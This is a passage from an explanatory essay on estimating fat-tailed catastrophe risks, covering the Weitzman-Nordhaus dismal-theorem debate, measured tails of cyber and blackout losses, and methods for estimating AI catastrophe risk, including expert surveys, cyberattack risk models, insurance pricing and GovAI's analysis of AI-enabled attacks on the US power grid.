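The economist William Nordhaus responded within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He published a fuller version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, in 2010.

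Nordhaus objects that the theorem assumes people regard zero consumption as infinitely bad. He imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, the world should pay however small the chance of impact, even if it were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results for extreme losses, those models' conclusions also depend on a formula that nobody has tested for such losses.

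Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is as fat as Weitzman claims. Scientists learn about warming from physics as well as from samples of past data. Ice cores covering about 400,000 years show temperature and carbon dioxide rising together. Warming also raises carbon dioxide, so the raw relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes and can serve as an upper bound, which Nordhaus puts at around 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. But a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, and Weitzman had already argued in 2009 that the harm at such temperatures is practically unbounded.

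The two also disagreed about how to combine the evidence. Weitzman had averaged the upper 5% levels from 22 climate studies. Nordhaus objected that this gives a weak study as much influence as a strong one. In his example, averaging the results of a 10-observation study and a 10,000-observation study gives a margin about 18 times too wide. Weitzman answered that the climate studies used different models and were not repeated samples from the same one. He added that even if Nordhaus's method lowered the chance of exceeding 6.4°C from 5% to 2%, he would still be worried.

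Another objection is that the theorem does not account for the effect of any policy. Suppose the worst asteroids would kill everyone and nothing could stop them. They might dominate the expected loss, but they should not affect any decision, because every option leaves them equally likely. This objection is sound and applies well beyond climate change. A fat tail justifies spending only on measures that make extreme losses less likely or less severe.

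Finally, Nordhaus estimated the tail from the economic output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For ten-year declines of at least 15%, he estimates an exponent of 4.2. He calculates that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. If his exponent has the same meaning as in the power law above, the threshold equals the exponent rather than the exponent plus 1, which lowers it from 4 to 3. For declines of more than 70%, his estimate falls to 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, which does not rule out Weitzman's value of 2. The data are also weak evidence about a disaster that hits every country at once, because in these national disasters other countries could still trade and send aid.

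*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) estimated tail exponents from three widely used climate-economy models. Results from two did not support the theorem, while results from the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to distant harm. But the test can find a fat tail only if the modellers have allowed for one, and Weitzman (2011) uses a standard damage formula to show how much they can leave out. In that formula, 10°C of warming reduces world output by only 19%. With 2% annual growth for two centuries, people would then be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus designed the formula for small temperature changes.

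Even if the strict theorem fails, the tail may still account for much of the expected harm. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, which the UN's climate panel would call "extremely unlikely". Quiggin points out that most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by that definition.

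### What if losses have a limit?

Real losses have an upper limit, which makes their average finite. A data breach cannot expose more people than exist, and a blackout cannot cut off more power than customers were using. The power law's exponent determines how much the average depends on where that limit lies. This table shows the effect for losses that follow the power law up to the limit and then stop growing.

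| Largest possible loss | Average at a = 1.5 | Average at a = 1.1 | Average at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000m | 2.9m | 6.0m | 24m |
| 1,000,000m | 3.0m | 8.5m | 208m |
| 1,000,000,000m | 3.0m | 9.7m | 1,668m |
| No limit | 3m | 11m | Infinite |

The planner can ignore the limit when a = 1.5, but when a = 0.7, every thousandfold increase in the limit multiplies the average loss by eight or nine, so the average mostly reflects the planner's guess about the worst case. Weitzman makes the same point in reply to critics who would remove the infinity from his theorem by capping the losses. The answer becomes finite, but it depends on a cap that nobody knows how to set.

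Engineers do know some of these caps. The total demand on a grid limits how many megawatts a blackout can cut off. But the loss also depends on how long the power stays off, which has no equally clear cap.

Nordhaus's discussion of earthquakes suggests a check for planners who do not know the limit. Suppose a building code considers only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, and concludes that houses should stand 100 metres from a fault. The planners can repeat the analysis with earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the safe distance hardly changes, they can ignore the far tail. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the result depends on the rarest earthquakes they included, and they should say so when they publish it.

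### When the calculation itself is wrong

A fat tail can defeat a planner who has the right kind of model. A separate problem arises when the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a very low probability is really giving the probability on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be mistaken, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetical error. The full probability has two parts:

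P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a control centre has three backup systems, each of which fails once in every 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion emergencies. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have missed a shared component, such as faulty software, so that when one backup fails they all do. If they have missed one, the chance of all three failing in an emergency is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million, so the full risk is about 1,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the engineers made a mistake.

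Making the original calculation more precise would barely help. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the collider would create a disastrous black hole. Even with a figure that low, the total risk would still be about one in a million if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument and the risk given a flaw stayed the same. A second safety argument that shared no assumptions with the first would help much more, because the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

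The weak point of this reasoning is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. The figure of 1 in 1,000 follows from the design of the backup systems, but nobody has a comparable figure for black holes. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the risk were one in a billion even with a flawed proof, the total would stay at one in a billion. Accounting for possible flaws can also lower an estimate. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 50% but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is 1 in 1,000, the full probability is about 25%.

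### Measured tails: cyber losses

Many estimates of the tail exponent for cyber incidents are below 1. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each data breach and found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, with similar values across types and sizes of organisation. With an exponent that low, total losses grow faster than the length of the record. Even if breaches became no more frequent, ten times as many years would bring roughly 27 times the losses, so the average loss per breach would keep rising as the record grew.

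Financial losses look similar. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds that most have an infinite mean in every business sector, which could make the risk uninsurable because an insurer's premiums have to cover the average loss. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 from two other cyber studies. It also shows that cyber losses are extreme but not unique. A study of banks' operational losses found exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were clearly below 1 once the researcher allowed for statistical error.

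These estimates depend on the choice of curve. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes studies that fit breach sizes with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail but always a finite mean, or with a power law that has an upper limit. Within the range of the data, these curves can look much like a pure power law, but they imply very different averages. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) connects the choice of model to mispriced insurance premiums.

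A single exponent for all cyber risk may also be too crude. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and proposed classifying attacks by how fat their tails are. Public records also tend to miss incidents that companies keep quiet. The safest conclusion from exponents near 0.7 is that a past average is a poor forecast of future cyber losses. These exponents do not measure the tail of attacks that shut down a power grid, because most of the data concern stolen records and costs to companies.

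### Measured tails: blackouts

Many blackout studies publish an exponent that describes how the probability density falls with blackout size, which is one higher than the tail exponent a. The published figures below come from *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) and appear to be density exponents, so the last column subtracts 1 to give a.

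| Records | What the study measured | Published exponent | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy not supplied | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Europe, seven years | Energy not supplied | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Europe, seven years | Power lost | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Bonneville Power Administration, 14 years | Time to restore service | 1.84 | 0.84 |

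*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* directly measures a tail exponent of 1 for power lost in North America, which fits this pattern. It concludes that large blackouts, though rarer, carry much more total risk than small ones. The Bonneville figure, from a US federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, is for recovery time. An exponent below 1 would mean that the average time to restore service has no stable value. The longest outages in that record were even more common than the fitted curve implies.

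The power-law fits apply only to the largest events. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) describes a common method, which first finds the size above which a power law fits best, then estimates the exponent from the events above that size. The method rejects the power law if the remaining mismatch is too large to be explained by chance. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law covered 15% of events when size was measured by energy not supplied, 17% by restoration time and less than 10% by power lost. The fit for power lost used only 57 events.

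With so few events, the exponent could easily lie on either side of 1. If 57 events give an estimate of 1.1, the usual margin of two standard errors runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the average loss could be 3.5m or infinite. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) fitted the same US data in two ways and got different exponents, although both methods showed the same trend as demand on the grid rose.

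Most of the blackouts in these records were cascading failures that left the equipment largely intact, so they are weak evidence about disasters that destroy it. Anyone who extends the fitted curve from outages of hours or days to outages of months assumes that the same pattern continues. If it does not, most of the risk could come from Ord and colleagues' second term.

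## How the chance of an AI catastrophe is estimated

Analysts estimating the chance of a large blackout can start from records of smaller ones. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so analysts have to estimate their probability in other ways.

| Method | What people estimate | What comes out | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | How likely each level of harm is by a set date | A probability for each kind of risk | Whether the harm happens by that date |
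| Model of causal steps | How often attackers try, how often each step works and what damage follows | Expected harm per year, with a range | Attack records and tests of AI systems |
| Underwriting | How likely and how costly a specified event is | A loss estimate, and sometimes a premium | Insurance claims |

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the panel's anonymous answers and reasons. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

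For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" gave a 10% chance of catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy across a civilisation.

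These thresholds are far apart. US agencies value a life saved at $10 million or more when they assess regulations, which puts 1 million deaths at $10 trillion or more, at least a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both answer 10% while thinking of very different events, a problem Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

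On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The experts also estimated the chances with "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards. The table shows four of the risks they rated most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
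| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with safeguards, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. These reductions are experts' estimates, not measurements of what safeguards achieve. The survey did not say which safeguards to assume, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code. The largest reductions also came where the starting figures were highest and had the most room to fall.

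The panel did not estimate the chance of a long blackout. Damage to infrastructure was one of ten kinds of harm that any of the 24 risks could cause, and the experts gave no separate probability for it.

The estimates also depend on who joined the panel. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. People who worry about AI may be more willing to take part. For example, if those who answered put a risk at 20% on average, and those who declined would have said 5%, the average for all 826 would be about 8%. Nobody knows what those who declined would have said. Some averages come from as few as 34 people, who may have chosen their speciality because it worried them.

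The published margins show how far the average estimate might move with another sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the disaster itself is. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's public summary, states in its headline that the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The full study more carefully describes its figures as expert belief, not as "calibrated real-world frequencies".

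### Can forecasters check the experts?

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They attribute the difference to how catastrophe is defined, since one tournament counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people.

The definition of a catastrophe could greatly change its estimated probability. If death tolls follow a power law, raising the threshold 800-fold divides the probability by 800^a, where a is the tail exponent. A 10% chance of more than 1 million deaths then becomes about a 0.35% chance of more than 800 million deaths if a is 0.5, and about a 0.01% chance if a is 1. The survey and the tournaments could therefore both be right. But nobody has measured that exponent, and some of the catastrophes the panel had in mind may have been financial ones with few deaths.

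The two groups also have different skills. Tournaments often include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They call their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would count a forecaster's 1% as agreeing with an expert's 10%.

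A forecaster's record comes from questions whose answers are now known. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 10% happen about one time in ten. No AI catastrophe on the scale of these definitions has happened, so any closed question about one should have resolved as "no". A forecaster's record on elections or benchmark scores is therefore only indirect evidence of skill at predicting catastrophes.

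A single period without a catastrophe would also do little to show which estimate is better. If one person gave a catastrophe in that period a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, they gave its absence a 90% and a 99% chance respectively. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence therefore favours the second person's estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

The panel's 24 estimates are easier to test together than separately, but the panel did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. That chance depends on how much the risks overlap. If they were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, there would be only an 11% chance of reaching late 2030 without a catastrophe, so five years without one would be strong evidence against the estimates. But catastrophes could share causes, as Saeri and colleagues expect, and one event could belong to several categories. With complete overlap,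 the chance of no catastrophe would be as high as 78.5%, and five years without one would be only weak evidence against the estimates.

Even this test may not be possible. The figures assume no new safeguards, but governments or companies could introduce some before 2030. Judges would also need a rule for deciding whether privacy had collapsed and whether AI was the cause.

### Turning a benchmark score into expected harm

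A survey estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't show which steps toward it the experts disagree about. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a useful estimate needs a scenario that traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, with numbers for those steps. They write that published work on AI risk mostly measures what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk calculation, but the result should be expressed as the likelihood and amount of harm.

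Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carry out such calculations for nine kinds of cyberattack. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and two involve sabotage of critical infrastructure. For each kind, the expected harm in a year is:

Harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

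The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics such as gaining entry and moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 worked) × P(step 3 if step 2 worked) × …

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who get negligible help from AI, using case studies and data from police, security agencies and companies. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to complete a given test task. They considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and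 highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered again after a group discussion.

A computer combines the experts' answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the spread of results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

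This example uses invented numbers for attacks on water plants. Suppose AI systems start to pass a harder benchmark task, and experts judge that this would double the number of groups able to attempt an attack and make it easier to reach a plant's control network.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt an attack | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Enter the office network | 50% | 50% |
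| Reach the control network | 20% | 30% |
| Take over the controls | 40% | 40% |
| Stop the pumps | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$20 million** | **$60 million** |

The benchmark result triples the estimate of expected harm, but only because the experts judged that solving a test puzzle is some evidence of being able to attack a water plant. That judgement is the least reliable part of the method. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, although some of the modelled attacks depend on it.

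The best AI systems of October 2025 appear to have increased the harm in seven of the nine scenarios modelled, and AI able to complete all the benchmark tasks would increase it further. The October 2025 systems are no longer the best available. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help.

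The human panel estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. To cover more scenarios, including both infrastructure ones, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its figures. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also estimated much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

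### How errors multiply

The water-plant estimate of $60 million in expected harm is the product of seven numbers. If the true value of each is 1.5 times the estimate, the expected harm is about $1 billion, because 1.5 to the seventh power is about 17. If each estimate is 1.5 times too high, the expected harm is about $3.5 million. These two totals differ by a factor of almost 300, although each estimate is off by a factor of only 1.5.

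Independent errors partly cancel out. If each of the seven estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 3. But errors can share a cause. An expert who overrates AI in general, for example, will probably overrate it at every step. The simulation therefore draws all its values from one expert at a time. Mixing one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's success rates would make the total look more certain than it is.

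Steps can also depend on each other. Suppose half of all plants have weak defences, where each of an attack's four steps works 90% of the time, and half have strong defences, where each works 10% of the time. Across all plants, each step works half the time on average, and multiplying four halves gives a success rate of about 6%. The true rate is about 33%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably attacking a weak plant and is therefore likely to succeed at the rest. Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

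Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to work if the one before it has worked. In the example, this raises the estimate to about 28%. It would reach the full 33% if the experts took the question to mean that all the earlier steps had worked.

The tail enters mainly through the damage estimate. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues fit a curve with a lower limit, a most likely value and an upper limit. Its average is:

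Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With a lower limit of $10 million, a most likely value of $50 million and an upper limit of $100 million, the average is about $52 million. If the upper limit is raised to $10 billion, the average becomes $1.7 billion, although the most likely value is the same. As with the capped power laws, the result depends on a guess about the worst case.

Researchers can use records of ordinary attacks to check estimates of the early steps of an attack and the number of attempts. These records are much less useful for checking estimates of sabotage that shuts down a large plant. The models also measure harm only in dollars, which leaves out some of the worst consequences. Murray and colleagues note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

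### Writing disasters and pricing them

A model of causal steps covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. Carpenter and colleagues want to add to that list through a process they call dark speculation. They sort disasters into those that people have observed, those imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round is meant to move a disaster from the third group to the second.

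A round begins when an insurer, charity, government body or other agency writes a detailed disaster narrative. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains, exposing 5,000 passengers. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency adds these figures to the estimates for other imagined and observed disasters, publishes the narrative and the revised total, and starts again. Decision-makers use the total, and they can also study the narrative for ways to interrupt the plot, such as monitoring laboratories.

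The mathematics is a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes a loss Z:

Total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of disasters in the period. If ξ is the average loss per disaster and σ² is the variance of those losses, then:

Expected loss per year = λξ

Variance per year = λ(σ² + ξ²)

A disaster that happens on average once in 200 years (a rate λ of 0.005 a year) and always costs $100 billion (ξ) has an expected loss of λξ, or $500 million a year. The standard deviation is about $7 billion, because the loss in any given year is either zero or at least $100 billion. If an analyst who never speculates still has a probability π of noticing such a disaster, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average, which is $400 million a year if π is 20%.

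This result compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true value, which nobody observes. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that these errors average zero. The model also uses a constant λ for each kind of disaster, which is hard to defend while AI systems improve from month to month.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters because a vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Suppose the writers think a $10 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, which might persuade a regulator to delay or ban an AI system. Sceptical underwriters who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 would reduce the expected loss to $100 million a year.

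Separating the writers from the underwriters helps only if the underwriters are better judges. If they are just as alarmed as the writers, the process produces a false alarm that an analyst who never read the story might have avoided. In the favourable case, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters estimate frequency more accurately as the disaster gets larger. The opposite seems at least as likely, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest losses. If underwriters dismissed whatever they had never seen, they would also return to judging by the worst past event, the habit the process is meant to correct.

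The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program is a partial precedent for this process. In one exercise, officials described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and insurers estimated their losses. The officials did not ask for the probability of the attack, and estimating that is the harder half of the underwriters' job. To estimate losses, an insurer can count the insured buildings downwind of the corner. But the chance of an attack at that exact corner is close to zero, so a useful probability estimate has to cover all similar attacks without counting any twice.

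### What insurance policies reveal about the tail

Most AI risk does not yet have an insurance price. Such prices might be more trustworthy than a survey, because insurers have money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage" as of March 2026. This means ordinary policies, such as cyber or professional liability insurance, that could have to pay for AI losses even though the insurer did not charge for that risk. A low premium on such a policy is therefore not evidence that the insurer considers AI safe.

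Even if a policy were written for AI, its premium would reveal little about the size of losses above its limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million or more, and its policy pays up to $10 million. The insurer expects to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, a year for those losses, whether they are $10 million or $10 billion.

Exclusions, the clauses that list what a policy will not cover, are also ambiguous, because an insurer may exclude a loss that is too likely, that nobody can estimate, or that would hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million in a year. If all the customers use the same AI model and one defect triggers every claim,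 the average is still $10 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

This kind of correlated failure is a realistic concern because, according to the same blueprint, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The blueprint advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at those suppliers. Such an exclusion shows that the insurer could not afford or price the loss, but not that the loss is likely.

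Insurers will eventually learn from claims whether they charge enough for common losses, but for rare losses this takes much longer. An insurer that assumes a disaster happens once in 2,000 years, when the true rate is once in 200, still has a 95% chance of seeing no such disaster in its first decade. By then, the AI systems it insured would be long out of date.

By the blueprint's estimate, private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Saeri and colleagues set their financial threshold for catastrophe at $100 billion, so private insurance would run out before a loss reached that threshold. For losses beyond private capacity, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests further layers of cover. AI developers could form a mutual, a fund through which they insure one another, as nuclear power companies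 have done. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. Governments would cover the largest losses.

The case for arranging a public backstop in advance rests on what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. According to the blueprint, an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers and investors reacted in the same way. Several insurers helped write the blueprint, and they would benefit if taxpayers took on the largest losses.

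Of these proposals, catastrophe bonds would reveal the most about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If investors bought a bond that paid 5% a year more than a safe investment but became worthless after a defined AI disaster, they presumably would put the annual chance of that disaster at no more than about 5%. Their estimate could be much lower, because investors also demand a higher return for a risk they find hard to judge. A government guarantee provides no such estimate unless the government charges for it.

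## How AI could cause a long infrastructure failure

To price a bond against an AI disaster, investors need some idea of how it would happen. AI could contribute to a long infrastructure failure in three ways. In an attack, people use AI to disable a power grid or water system. In an accident, an AI system that helps run the equipment makes a mistake. In a correlated failure, many systems stop together because they depend on the same software, supplier or AI model. These can overlap, since attackers look for flaws that many targets share, but different evidence is relevant to each.

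The Iberian grid collapsed in April 2025 and was back within a day. For a failure to last weeks, something must also stop engineers from repairing or restarting the system.

### A week without power for 100 million people

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, examines one attack in depth in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026). It estimates that a blackout would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage.

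That comes to 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 each. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate is a little over half of what the affected people would normally produce. This is plausible as an average, although the daily cost would start lower and rise as backup supplies ran out.

According to GovAI, such an attack would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack on record. A comparison with the best-known one, in Ukraine in December 2015, gives a similar ratio.

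| Event | Who lost power | For how long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | At most 56,000 customer-days |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | More than 50 million people | Equivalent to about 9 hours of total blackout | About 20 million person-days |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | About 100 million people | About a week | About 700 million person-days |

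A customer here is a metered home or business, so one customer often represents several people. Even allowing for that, the Iberian blackout was more than a hundred times as disruptive as the Ukrainian attack, and nobody attacked the Iberian grid. GovAI's scenario is about 35 times larger than the Iberian blackout. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, March 2026) reported that the US had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official called the threat "escalating and intensifying".

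### Why coordination is the hard part

GovAI considers two ways to cause a blackout of this size. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, so that recovery would have to wait for repairs or replacements. Or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it by defeating the operators' attempts to restart the grid.

GovAI finds no single technical task in either case so difficult that an attacker who mastered it could easily do the rest. The main constraint appears to be the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

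Attacking many sites is much harder than attacking a few. Substations and power plants differ in their equipment and security, so breaking into one may not help much with the next. The attackers need people who understand grid engineering as well as people who can break into networks. They also have to keep every intrusion hidden until the day of the attack. If each intrusion has a 2% chance of being discovered before then, attackers who need ten sites have an 82% chance of keeping them all secret. With 100 sites the chance falls to 13%, and with 300 it is about one in 430. A single discovery might not end the campaign, but it could prompt a warning that leads every utility to look for the same intruders.

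The number of targets may also be growing. Stockton's *Surfing the Wave* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025) argues that solar panels, batteries and other small power sources spread generation over many sites, so an attacker would have to disrupt far more of them to cause a blackout. This advantage shrinks if one company's software controls thousands of those sites, because an attacker could reach them all through that company.

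Other analysts think far fewer targets might be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages. Such a blackout could still be short if operators routed power around the damage, so starting a blackout may require hitting far fewer targets than keeping 100 million people without power for a week.

Experts also disagree about how easily an attack would spread through a grid. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 18 specialists in grid cybersecurity about four types of attack. Their answers varied widely on both likelihood and impact, and their average confidence in many of the estimates was below 25%. Published models conflict too. One study suggested that attackers could cause a blackout by using hacked household devices to raise demand suddenly by 2%, while later work found only minimal effects from a 10%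 jump. Given this disagreement, an estimate much more precise than GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds of targets would be hard to justify.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

GovAI examined whether the $100 billion attack scenario would be a good basis for a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards. It concluded that the scenario is a poor basis for requiring costly measures designed specifically against it. The argument depends on who the attacker is.

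An AI system that let lower-skilled groups black out a third of the US would have to supply nearly all the planning and technical work. GovAI expects such a system would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. If so, a developer who waited for this ability to appear before acting would respond too late to those larger risks.

The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack without AI. GovAI believes the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. Making the attack easier for a state that has already decided against it might change little, so AI's effect on this part of the risk is unclear.

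GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier" and says they may provide more useful thresholds. At the same $143 per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people losing power for a week, or somewhat more than 100 million losing it for 17 hours, because the first day of an outage costs the least. Ordinary failures have come close to this scale. The official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for its cost in the US. An attacker aiming for $10 billion in damage might therefore only need to set off a similar cascade, without having to keep operators from restoring power for a week.

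Murray and colleagues model even smaller attacks on infrastructure. One targets a regional utility with about 500,000 customers, and another targets a company with 7 to 9 million. The worst blackout they model leaves about 1 million customers without power. If each customer account covers two or three people, a week-long blackout of that size would cost $2 billion to $3 billion at GovAI's rate.

GovAI's reasoning about states sets wartime aside, which is where it is weakest. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion piece about the war with Iran, reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in the summer of 2026. The plant was minor and the damage small, but the report suggests that a state at war may attack power supplies it would leave alone in peacetime.

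A scenario can also be a poor trigger for safeguards and still account for much of the risk. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, attacks that cost $100 billion to $1 trillion add as much to the expected loss as those that cost $10 billion to $100 billion. GovAI's argument is about what should trigger safeguards, and GovAI still uses the larger scenario to study the wider range of cyber risks to infrastructure.

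### Lloyd's and the cost of a longer blackout

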